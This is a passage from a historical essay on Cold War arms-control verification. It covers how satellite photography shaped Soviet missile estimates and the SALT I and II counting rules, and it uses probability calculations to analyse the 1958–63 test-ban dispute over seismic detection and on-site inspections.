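Suppose each complex had a 50 per cent chance of being seen, independently of the others. If the Soviets had 10 complexes, 638 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of seen and unseen would include five sightings or fewer, a chance of about 62 per cent. With 20 complexes, it would be 21,700 patterns out of 1,048,576, or about 2 per cent. Five sightings are therefore much more consistent with a programme of 10 complexes than with one of 20.

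The result depends on coverage. If each complex had only a 25 per cent chance of being seen, the chance of five or fewer sightings among 20 complexes would rise from 2 per cent to 62 per cent. Five sightings would then be no argument against a large programme. That was roughly the Air Force's position before the satellites.

In June the majority thought that 50 to 100 launchers meant 10 to 15 complexes already in operation. By September the photographs had shown at most one, Plesetsk. If 10 had existed, each with an even chance of being seen, the chance of seeing one or none would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent.

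Several of the assumptions are shaky:

- Half the likely area is not the same as a 50 per cent chance for each complex. The Soviets might have put their sites in the places that analysts thought unlikely, or hidden them better in some regions than in others.
- Sightings were not independent. One bank of cloud or one failed mission could hide several neighbouring sites at once.
- Interpreters could recognise only what resembled the test range, and Plesetsk shows how long a site could remain ambiguous.
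- A complex begun in August would not appear in a photograph taken in July.

The State Department's October 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, lists 18 ICBM complexes, all begun before December 1961. If all 18 had been visible in the summer of 1961, the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been about 5 per cent. Some had therefore probably not been started, or had only just been started, when the satellite passed over.

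A launch complex took 18 months to two years to build, so a site too new to show up on film could not yet launch a missile. The calculation was therefore a much more reliable guide to what the Soviets could fire in 1961 than to what they had decided to build.

### What the photographs left open

Air Force intelligence rejected the September figure. It estimated that the Soviets had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later. Its officers pointed out that SS-6 test firings were continuing, that the missile had been fit for deployment for 18 months, and that the Soviets could have adapted the new pads to take it. The majority agreed that adapting the pads was technically feasible but noted that it would mean redesigning much of the handling and fuelling equipment. Photographs of an empty pad could not show which missile it would hold. The Air Force also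 cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial ICBM force. This was a poor argument, since a bluffing government would have behaved the same way.

American analysts later put the number of deployed Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 at four, all for SS-6s at a single complex. Counting the pads at Tyuratam brings the total to about 10, the bottom of the September range. The complex was evidently Plesetsk, which analysts did not firmly identify from satellite photographs until 1962. So in the summer of 1961, satellite photographs clearly showed three complexes that were not yet working, but did not clearly show the only working one.

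| Estimate | Majority, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Majority, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1959 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Later American figures, deployed launchers only | 4 | | 90–95 | |

The September forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 also held up well. The 1963 estimate gives 90 to 95 deployed launchers for that date, or 105 to 110 with the test range, and 105 to 120 deployed launchers on 1 October. But the forecast was partly lucky, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Its high end assumed that the Soviets would have started 12 complexes, with eight launchers each, by the end of 1961, when in fact they had started 18. They then interrupted the programme in the summer and autumn of 1962, apparently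 because of technical trouble with the new missiles, so fewer launchers were ready than the number of building sites would have suggested.

In the same September estimate, the agencies kept their figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and said they were now more confident in it. In the photographs, interpreters had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. Analysts had believed that these missiles belonged to mobile units because their support equipment travelled on trucks, but most if not all of the units turned out to use fixed sites.

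The medium-range forecast was much less accurate. In September 1961 the agencies expected the Soviet force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles to reach 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963 and then level off. By mid-1963 they were counting 660 to 700. Satellites had found nearly all of these launchers as the Soviets built them, but the analysts admitted in the 1963 estimate that they still struggled to understand why the Soviet Union wanted so many.

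## National technical means and the weapons SALT could count

In 1963 no treaty gave the United States the right to photograph Soviet missile launchers from orbit, and the Soviet Union, which had shot down a U-2, might eventually try to shoot down a satellite. In 1972 the two governments agreed in writing not to interfere with each other's satellites. At the same time they set their first limits on long-range missiles, and chose to limit the parts of the missile force that satellites could count.

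### How photography from orbit became acceptable

The Soviet government did not ask anyone's permission before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, crossed the United States in October 1957. Muszyński-Sulima sees this as the precedent that Eisenhower had failed to get at Geneva, because it implied that an object in orbit was not trespassing. But the Soviet government objected once American satellites carried cameras. In 1962 its delegates at the United Nations proposed declaring that gathering intelligence from satellites was incompatible with the peaceful exploration of space. American delegates answered that observing a country from orbit was no different from looking at its coast from the high seas, which anyone may do.

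The Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites, called Zenit, in 1962, although Muszyński-Sulima puts the first launch a year later. In 1963 Soviet diplomats dropped the objection. They had probably realised that a ban would now hurt the Soviet Union too, but this is an inference from the timing, since most of the Soviet records are still closed.

Neither government announced the new arrangement. From 1962 both reported their launches to a United Nations register, but they did not have to say what a satellite was for. Officials in Washington would not confirm that reconnaissance satellites existed. President Lyndon Johnson revealed the secret in 1967, in remarks not meant for publication. He said space photography was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has".

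The silence spared both governments the embarrassment of admitting that a rival's cameras passed overhead every day, but it became awkward for an American president who had to convince the Senate that he could check a treaty. In October 1978, with SALT II nearly finished, President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States used photographic satellites to monitor arms control agreements. He released no pictures, and the Corona film stayed secret until 1995.

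### The promises of 1972

President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty.

Both agreements contain the same three promises about verification, in Article XII of the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) and Article V of the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972). Each side would use its own national technical means to check on the other, would not interfere with the other side's means, and would not deliberately conceal things to hinder the checking.

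These articles do not use the word "satellite". Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, said in an address on SALT that Washington and Moscow both knew what "national technical means" meant, and that "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way". Neither side had to list its sensors, but each had to use them in a way that complied with international law. By 1972 photography from orbit met that requirement, while flying a U-2 through Soviet airspace did not. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such means and banning interference with them.

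The 1972 rule against interfering with reconnaissance satellites made blinding one a breach in itself. The satellites were vulnerable because they followed predictable paths, could not be hidden and carried optics that a strong laser could blind. From 1968 the Soviet Union tested a satellite that could close in on another and destroy it, then suspended the tests, apparently to help the SALT talks. Without the rule, a state that meant to cheat could have blinded the other side's satellites before starting prohibited construction. The other side would have lost its evidence just when it needed it, and the blinding would not have counted as a breach. Under the rule, a state whose satellite camera failed had to rule out an ordinary malfunction, but it did not have to prove what was happening on the ground.

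The promise still allowed both sides to build anti-satellite weapons and test them on their own targets, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976. The Carter administration held talks on restricting such weapons, but they produced no agreement. Strictly, the promise protected only satellites that were checking the treaty. But nobody on the ground could tell whether a camera was counting silos for the treaty or picking targets for a war, so in peacetime the promise protected both uses.

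The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a factory that had always assembled missiles indoors could continue to do so. The Americans were particularly concerned about submarines. Analysts could count a submarine's missile tubes once it left the building hall for fitting out, unless the berth was covered. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed for the record that the article applied to fitting out and berthing submarines. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union.

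### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments handled complaints through a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each government sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission could not impose sanctions.

The commission's early record was good. According to a commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, whenever the United States raised a question about the SALT I agreements, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern. In 1973, American satellites found new Soviet silos of an unusual design. Soviet delegates said they were underground launch-control posts, and the Americans came to accept this as the work progressed. Soviet delegates also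 raised complaints, including one about shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos during construction. SALT II prohibited both sides from covering silos with shelters that impeded verification.

In 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed special-purpose silos among the alleged Soviet infractions. It also argued that Soviet negotiators had deliberately left crucial terms in SALT I undefined to suit weapons they were developing. The history of the "heavy" missile supports this. The Interim Agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on what a heavy missile was, and the United States put its own definition on record. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it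 replaced, without breaking any rule it had accepted.

The language on silo size was also ambiguous. The two sides had agreed that a modernised silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent of its present dimensions. A silo that is 15 per cent wider and no deeper has 1.15² = 1.32 times its original volume. If it is also 15 per cent deeper, the figure is 1.15³ = 1.52. The SALT II negotiators removed the ambiguity by capping the increase in volume at 32 per cent, however the builders divided it between width and depth.

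Much of the commission's routine work was agreeing how each side would show that it had got rid of a weapon. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems*, crews who had destroyed a silo at a missile-defence test range had to wait six months before filling it with earth, which gave the other side's satellites plenty of clear days to photograph the hole. According to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a paper for the US Congress, crews dismantled an ICBM silo by stripping out the cables, cutting the power connections, destroying the silo and filling it in. They could retire a submarine's launchers by cutting out the section of hull that held the tubes and welding the rest together.

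### Why SALT I limited launchers

The committee that assessed American options for SALT was called the Verification Panel. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired it, and the Department of Defense describes it in an official history as the principal forum for this work. The Americans therefore considered what they could check when they discussed what to limit.

Launchers were the easiest thing to check. Satellites could count silos and, whenever a submarine was in port, the launch tubes that sit in rows under hatches on its deck. But a spare missile can be stored in a shed, a missile's warheads are hidden under its nose cone, and its accuracy depends mostly on the guidance equipment inside. Lowenthal writes that SALT I limited launchers, instead of missiles or warheads, partly because of what each side could monitor.

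Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building a fixed ICBM launcher after 1 July 1972, although each could finish those already under construction. The text gave no ICBM totals, but by the American count the freeze left the United States with 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers, each side had to retire an older launcher for every new one. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had many more. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the number of areas to one.

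The freeze on offensive launchers still allowed the number of warheads to grow. Article IV of the Interim Agreement let both sides modernise and replace their missiles, and the United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several. By 1979 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with three independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without any new excavation that a satellite could detect. The increase was larger at sea, where some 496 submarine tubes held MIRVed missiles, mostly or entirely Poseidons. At Lowenthal's average of nine or ten warheads per Poseidon, they carried roughly 4,500 to 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more.

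### Counting by type in SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both honoured its terms until 1986. However, the Soviet Union did not make the reductions the treaty would have required if it had entered into force.

The negotiators could not look inside a silo, so they based the counting rules on what they could observe during test flights. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, which releases them one at a time towards different targets. Radars and other sensors outside the Soviet Union could detect these releases. The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) counted every missile of a given type as MIRVed once either side had flight-tested that type with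 two or more independently targeted warheads, even if a particular missile carried only one. Likewise, if one launcher of a given type had ever held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers.

The negotiators made an exception for two missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for MIRVed ones. The two sides agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both fields as MIRVed. If either side built or converted launchers later, it had to make the MIRVed ones look different from the outside.

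Two further rules stopped each side from adding warheads to existing types of ICBM. The first limited each missile to the most warheads its type had already carried in a test, which was seven for the American Minuteman III and ten for the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18. The second applied the same limit to the bus's release manoeuvres, including those that released nothing. Without the second rule, the Soviet Union could have rehearsed releasing 14 warheads while dropping only ten. Lowenthal mentions reports that it had already done so.

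Suppose an American analyst counts 308 SS-18 silos. The missile came in versions with one, eight or ten warheads, and Lowenthal's figures for 1982 imply that 58 missiles carried one, 225 carried eight and 25 carried ten. The true total is therefore:

58 × 1 + 225 × 8 + 25 × 10 = 2,108 warheads

A photograph of the silo doors shows none of this. But the SS-18 has been flight-tested with ten warheads, so all 308 silos count against the limit on MIRVed launchers, including the 58 that hold single-warhead missiles. Ten is also the most warheads any SS-18 may carry, so the force can legally have at most 308 × 10 = 3,080. This gives the analyst an upper limit on the number of warheads, though not the true number.

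Applying the same method to every type gave the treaty's totals. The figures below come from the declarations the two governments exchanged at the signing, as reprinted by the National Academies.

| What counted | Ceiling | Soviet Union, June 1979 | United States, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 | 2,504 | 2,283 |
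| MIRVed missile launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 752 | 1,049 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 | 752 | 1,046 |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 | 608 | 550 |

To comply fully, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33. Both countries could still have deployed more MIRVs under the limits. The Soviet Union, for example, could have converted another 212 ICBM launchers to MIRVed missiles and stayed within every limit.

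Aircraft needed a different rule, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II exempted an aircraft of a bomber type only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features that a satellite could see and that affected what the aircraft could do. A lack of bomb-bay doors would qualify, for instance, because a tanker without them cannot drop bombs, but different paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 of its Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty entering into force. For existing types of heavy bomber with long-range cruise missiles, a visible mark was enough, and the United States later marked some of its B-52s with rounded fairings at the wing roots.

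### Mobile missiles, cruise missiles and the Backfire

The limits worked best for large objects that stayed in one place and had one purpose. A missile on a truck can leave a photographed site within an hour, and two photographs taken a day apart may show the same launcher twice or not at all. In the SALT I talks, the United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs. It dropped the demand six days before the signing and declared that it would consider deployment of these missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

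In SALT II the two sides temporarily banned mobile ICBMs in a protocol that would expire at the end of 1981. They dealt more firmly with the Soviet SS-16, an ICBM suited to mobile use. It shared its first two stages with the SS-20, a medium-range mobile missile that the treaty did not limit. If the Soviet Union had stockpiled the remaining parts, it could have quickly turned SS-20s into ICBMs. It therefore promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to make its third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. Satellites could not see whether a factory was making these parts. The ban on testing was easier to check, and the Soviet Union could not safely rely in a war on a missile it had not flown for years.

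Cruise missiles were harder still. They are small pilotless aircraft that ships, submarines, trucks and bombers can all carry. Neither a cruise missile's shape nor its test flights reliably reveal its range or whether its warhead is nuclear, and a tester can always hide the range by stopping a flight early. SALT II set the dividing line at 600 km and again counted by type, so one flight beyond that distance made every missile of the type count as long-range. The two sides then limited the aircraft that carried the missiles, because the aircraft were easier to see. Each bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted under the ceiling of 1,320, and no existing type of bomber could carry more than 20 of them. For long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, the two sides agreed only to ban deployment until the end of 1981, in the same protocol. After that, each side could deploy them unless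 the two had agreed otherwise.

Since early 1975, the two main obstacles in the talks had been cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber the Americans called Backfire, according to an account held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Satellites could count Backfires on a runway, but the argument was about whether the aircraft could reach the United States, which depended on its fuel, its load and whether it refuelled in flight. The negotiators left it out of the count. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not raise its production rate, which he confirmed would stay at or below 30 a year. The United States could check the production rate reasonably well over time, but it relied on Brezhnev's word for the rest.

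### Encrypted telemetry

Verifying some SALT II limits depended on intercepting signals from missiles. The treaty allowed each side to introduce only one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one in its number of stages or type of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight, the combined weight of a missile's warheads, its bus and any decoys, doesn't show in a photograph. Lowenthal explains that radar can observe a bus releasing its warheads, but estimating throw-weight depends largely on intercepting the missile's telemetry from launch to re-entry, and then on long calculations.

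During the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of this telemetry. As a compromise, SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its signals unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty, but it did not specify which signals the other side needed. To complain effectively, American officials would have to tell the Soviets which channels they could intercept and what they learned from them. The Soviets could then encrypt those channels more carefully, so a government might well prefer to keep listening without complaining.

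Opinions differed on how much encryption hindered verification. Lowenthal reported in 1982 that the Soviets were often accused of using it for that purpose, but that American officials denied it had had that effect. Two years later the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the provision. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had told the Senate that a new missile needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. His argument is persuasive for new missiles, because it would be difficult to hide all the relevant data from so many flights, but weaker for missiles already in service, which the Soviets tested only occasionally.

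### What a photograph of Krasnoyarsk could settle

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. Radars there are exposed to attack and badly placed to guide interceptors across the interior, so a radar's position was evidence of its purpose. Because large radars take years to build, the rule made it possible to spot preparations for a forbidden defence by satellite long before the defence could work.

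In 1983 an American satellite photographed an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. The radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. It was discovered years before it could operate, which gave the kind of warning the negotiators had wanted. But the siting rule applied only to early-warning radars, and the two sides had already agreed to treat radars for tracking objects in space differently in some respects. For example, a statement on missile-defence testing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission* exempts them. The Soviet explanation that Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space was therefore well chosen, because photographs of a half-built radar cannot prove how it will be used.

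The Americans had to argue from the building's appearance and orientation. It closely resembled a known Soviet early-warning radar at Pechora, and it pointed in a direction that filled a gap in the Soviet warning network. The Standing Consultative Commission did not resolve the matter. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen walk around the site, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. The American evidence had changed little by then, but Soviet policy had changed in many other respects. The commission had handled silos and shelters well because both governments wanted to protect the agreements, but it could do little about a large and expensive violation while neither government had much interest in a quiet settlement.

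### Did SALT limit the wrong things?

Critics objected that SALT limited what was visible rather than what was dangerous. The Heritage Foundation argued that American officials had trusted their satellites so much that they relaxed their verification standards, and had assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating. But much of what worried the critics involved no cheating. SALT II permitted the Soviet Union 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers, which could have been 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six each. That force would have carried 6,152 warheads, nearly six for every American ICBM silo.

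The counting rules may even have made this worse. A launcher counted the same toward the MIRV ceiling whether its missile carried two warheads or ten, so both sides had a reason to put as many on each missile as the treaty allowed. A missile with many warheads can threaten several silos, and it is also a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy ten. In a crisis, each side might therefore feel some pressure to fire first.

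Defenders of SALT reply that no other limit was then available, and they are right about a direct count of warheads. Lowenthal saw no sure way to find out how many warheads a missile in its launcher carried without physically inspecting it. He thought the Soviet Union would probably reject such inspection, and perhaps the United States would too. A single inspection would also have established little, since crews could have changed the load the following week.

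The reply is weaker for MIRVs as a class. Neither side could rely on MIRVs without testing them, and the tests were visible from outside, so each government could have checked an early enough test ban without entering the other's territory. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban testing and deployment but insisted on on-site inspection, which it had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have been very hard to check from outside. American engineers had nearly finished their tests, while the Soviets had not yet flown a MIRV. A test ban would have preserved the American lead, and a ban on deployment alone would have let the Soviet Union catch up. Potter (1977) rejected the common belief that the chance for a verifiable ban had passed once the United States began deploying Minuteman III.

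The limits of satellite photography largely explain why SALT counted launchers, but not why SALT I left MIRVs unrestricted. That was mainly because neither the US nor the Soviet Union would accept a ban on terms that suited the other.

The limits on visible things were still worth having. The Soviet Union had gone from a little over 100 deployed ICBM launchers in late 1963 to about 1,600 in 1972, and American planners could not know where it would stop. In 1979 it declared 1,398 ICBM launchers. Perhaps it would have stopped anyway, since it was turning to submarines and MIRVs, but planners no longer had to prepare for thousands more silos. The test-based rules in SALT II also limited warheads indirectly. If the Soviets had put 14 warheads on each of their 308 SS-18s instead of ten, they would have gained 1,232 warheads without building any new silos.

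Counting by type became much less useful when governments wanted to cut the warheads themselves. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a limit of 2,500 warheads on each side's ICBMs. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried three each, or 1,650 in all, well under the limit. But the type had been flight-tested with seven. If each missile had counted as carrying seven, only 357 would have fitted under the limit, and the United States would have had to scrap the other 193 because of warheads they did not carry. The alternative was to let the other side's inspectors look under the nose cone and count the warheads.

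## How much certainty is enough: the test-ban dispute

SALT avoided the question of inspections by setting limits on things satellites could count, but the question had come up earlier, in talks on banning nuclear tests. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on every nuclear explosion, including those deep underground, where the rock traps the radioactive debris. By February 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number.

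The underlying dispute between the two governments was over how high the chance of catching a violation must be before a government prefers an agreement to none. The chance of detection depends on instruments and on how well people read them. Whether that chance is high enough also depends on what a cheat would gain, what it would lose if caught, and what would happen without a treaty, so two people can agree on the chance and still disagree about whether it is enough. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) observe that governments kept asking technical experts to decide what was enough, which is a political question.

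### The Conference of Experts

In March 1958 the Soviet government, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick but proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, then agreed to the study. The scientists met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August.

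The experts soon agreed that explosions in the air and the oceans could be detected by their sound, radio waves or debris. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The experts had data from one fully contained underground test, the American Rainier explosion of 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (kt, thousands of tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes a day shake the ground as strongly as Rainier did.

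The only method they accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is up in some places and down in others. But the first movement from a small tremor is easily lost in background noise. Western experts also pointed out that anyone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires, and pass off an explosion as an earthquake, so they would not rely on stations with only Soviet staff.

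The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts worldwide. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kt or more. The experts estimated that this would leave 20 to 100 unexplained earthquakes a year on the continents. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

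Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October, and all three governments soon stopped testing.

### New data and muffled explosions

Just before the pause, the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that the agreed network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kt or more, not 5 kt. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would look like 5 kt explosions.

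Soviet and American scientists argued over these results in Geneva that November and December, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Each side fitted a line relating an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* to its yield *Y* in kilotons. The Americans used all the readings, while the Soviets left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes:

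- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kt the two lines give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. At 1 kt they give 3.65 and 4.2, and the difference matters because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans concluded that about 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1 kt explosion. The Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he saw no sign in the records that either side was arguing in bad faith.

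The Americans also presented a theory of how to cheat. Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed it at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban. If a bomb went off in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300 kt explosion might look like a 1 kt one. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways around it. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a ban, helped present the theory and thought it was sound.

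A panel of American scientists had suggested in March 1959 that a tenfold reduction was more realistic, and small chemical explosions in cavities later confirmed that the effect was real but smaller than 300-fold. The cav
ity would also be hard to dig. In 1962 American engineers planned one for an explosion of only 0.1 kt, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started the cavity, although they had no need to hide the work.

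### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a test ban that would exempt underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, which it estimated to be about 20 kilotons. It also proposed inspecting roughly 30 per cent of the unexplained tremors above that limit, which it expected to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators accepted the magnitude limit on condition that both sides also paused smaller tests, but insisted that the number of inspections was a political decision. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Khrushchev said, according to TIME's *Russia*.

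The pause in testing lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet on 1 September 1961. In November it withdrew its offer of inspections. Khrushchev renewed the offer in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. The bids below come mainly from TIME's *world test ban chronology* and the negotiators' letters. The last American bid comes from a press report that cites unnamed sources, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

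| Date | American demand (inspections a year) | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years, or about 4 | 2 or 3, with a hint of withdrawal |

Khrushchev may have thought in December that he was accepting an American offer. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had mentioned two to four inspections to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy (1963) replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had spoken only of eight to ten. Dean (1963) says in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that he answered "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov suggested two or three, though Kuznetsov reminded him that he had earlier talked of a "small" number. According to the State Department's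 *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet official later insisted that Khrushchev had been convinced three inspections would fully satisfy Washington.

Dean also explained how the Americans got their earlier range of 12 to 20 inspections a year. They wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists had estimated at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the Americans capped their demand at 20 inspections, which corresponds to 100 tremors.

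Science did affect how many inspections the United States demanded. By 1962 new research had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the United States reduced its demand roughly in proportion. But seismology could not determine whether to inspect 30 per cent of the unexplained tremors, as the Americans had proposed in 1960, or 20 per cent. The same research suggested that only 10 to 15 tremors above magnitude 4.75 would remain unexplained each year. Inspecting 20 per cent of them would mean two or three inspections a year, which was the Soviet offer. A complete ban would also have had to cover smaller tremors, so the Americans could fairly have asked for more.

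The Soviet figure had even less scientific basis. When Dean asked for evidence that each country's own instruments were good enough, Kuznetsov said it would only prolong the discussion. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to two or three only to get a treaty. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections were needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, describes three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and the record supports this view.

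### What the inspections could have caught

Suppose there are 20 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and one is a hidden test. If inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site, seven inspections would have a 35 per cent chance of catching it, and three would have a 15 per cent chance.

Three hidden tests are harder to get away with. They escape seven inspections only if all three are among the 13 tremors that nobody visits:

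13/20 × 12/19 × 11/18 ≈ 0.25

So seven inspections have about a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one hidden test. With three inspections, the chance of missing them all is 17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 ≈ 0.60, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tremors, counting the hidden tests as tremors.

| Unexplained tremors | Hidden tests | Chance of catching at least one with seven inspections | With three inspections |
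|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 99% | 71% |
| 20 | 1 | 35% | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 75% | 40% |
| 60 | 1 | 12% | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 32% | 14% |

Better seismographs could partly replace inspections. If they reduced the number of unexplained tremors from 20 to 10, three inspections would be almost as likely to catch a single test as seven had been.

A 35 per cent chance of being caught might be enough to deter a government, depending on what it stands to lose. Suppose the Soviet government gains 1 from a successful secret test and loses *L* if it is caught. With seven inspections, it can expect to gain from cheating if 0.65 is greater than 0.35 × *L*, or when *L* is below about 1.9. With three, it can expect to gain if *L* is below about 5.7. The four extra inspections would therefore deter a single test only if *L* is between about 1.9 and 5.7. If *L* is lower, seven inspections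 are not enough, and if it is higher, three are sufficient. Nobody in Washington could measure *L*, and more earthquake data would not have helped them do so.

In practice, inspectors would not have chosen which tremors to investigate at random. Kennedy told Khrushchev that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious, and inspectors would have gone there first. But they might still have missed a test, because under the 1958 report they would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles (about 100 to 200 square kilometres) around each tremor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3 kt device called Gnome in New Mexico. Its true position was outside the area that Soviet rules would have let inspectors search, and the seismic data put it 130 km deep, so it would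 have been classed as an earthquake.

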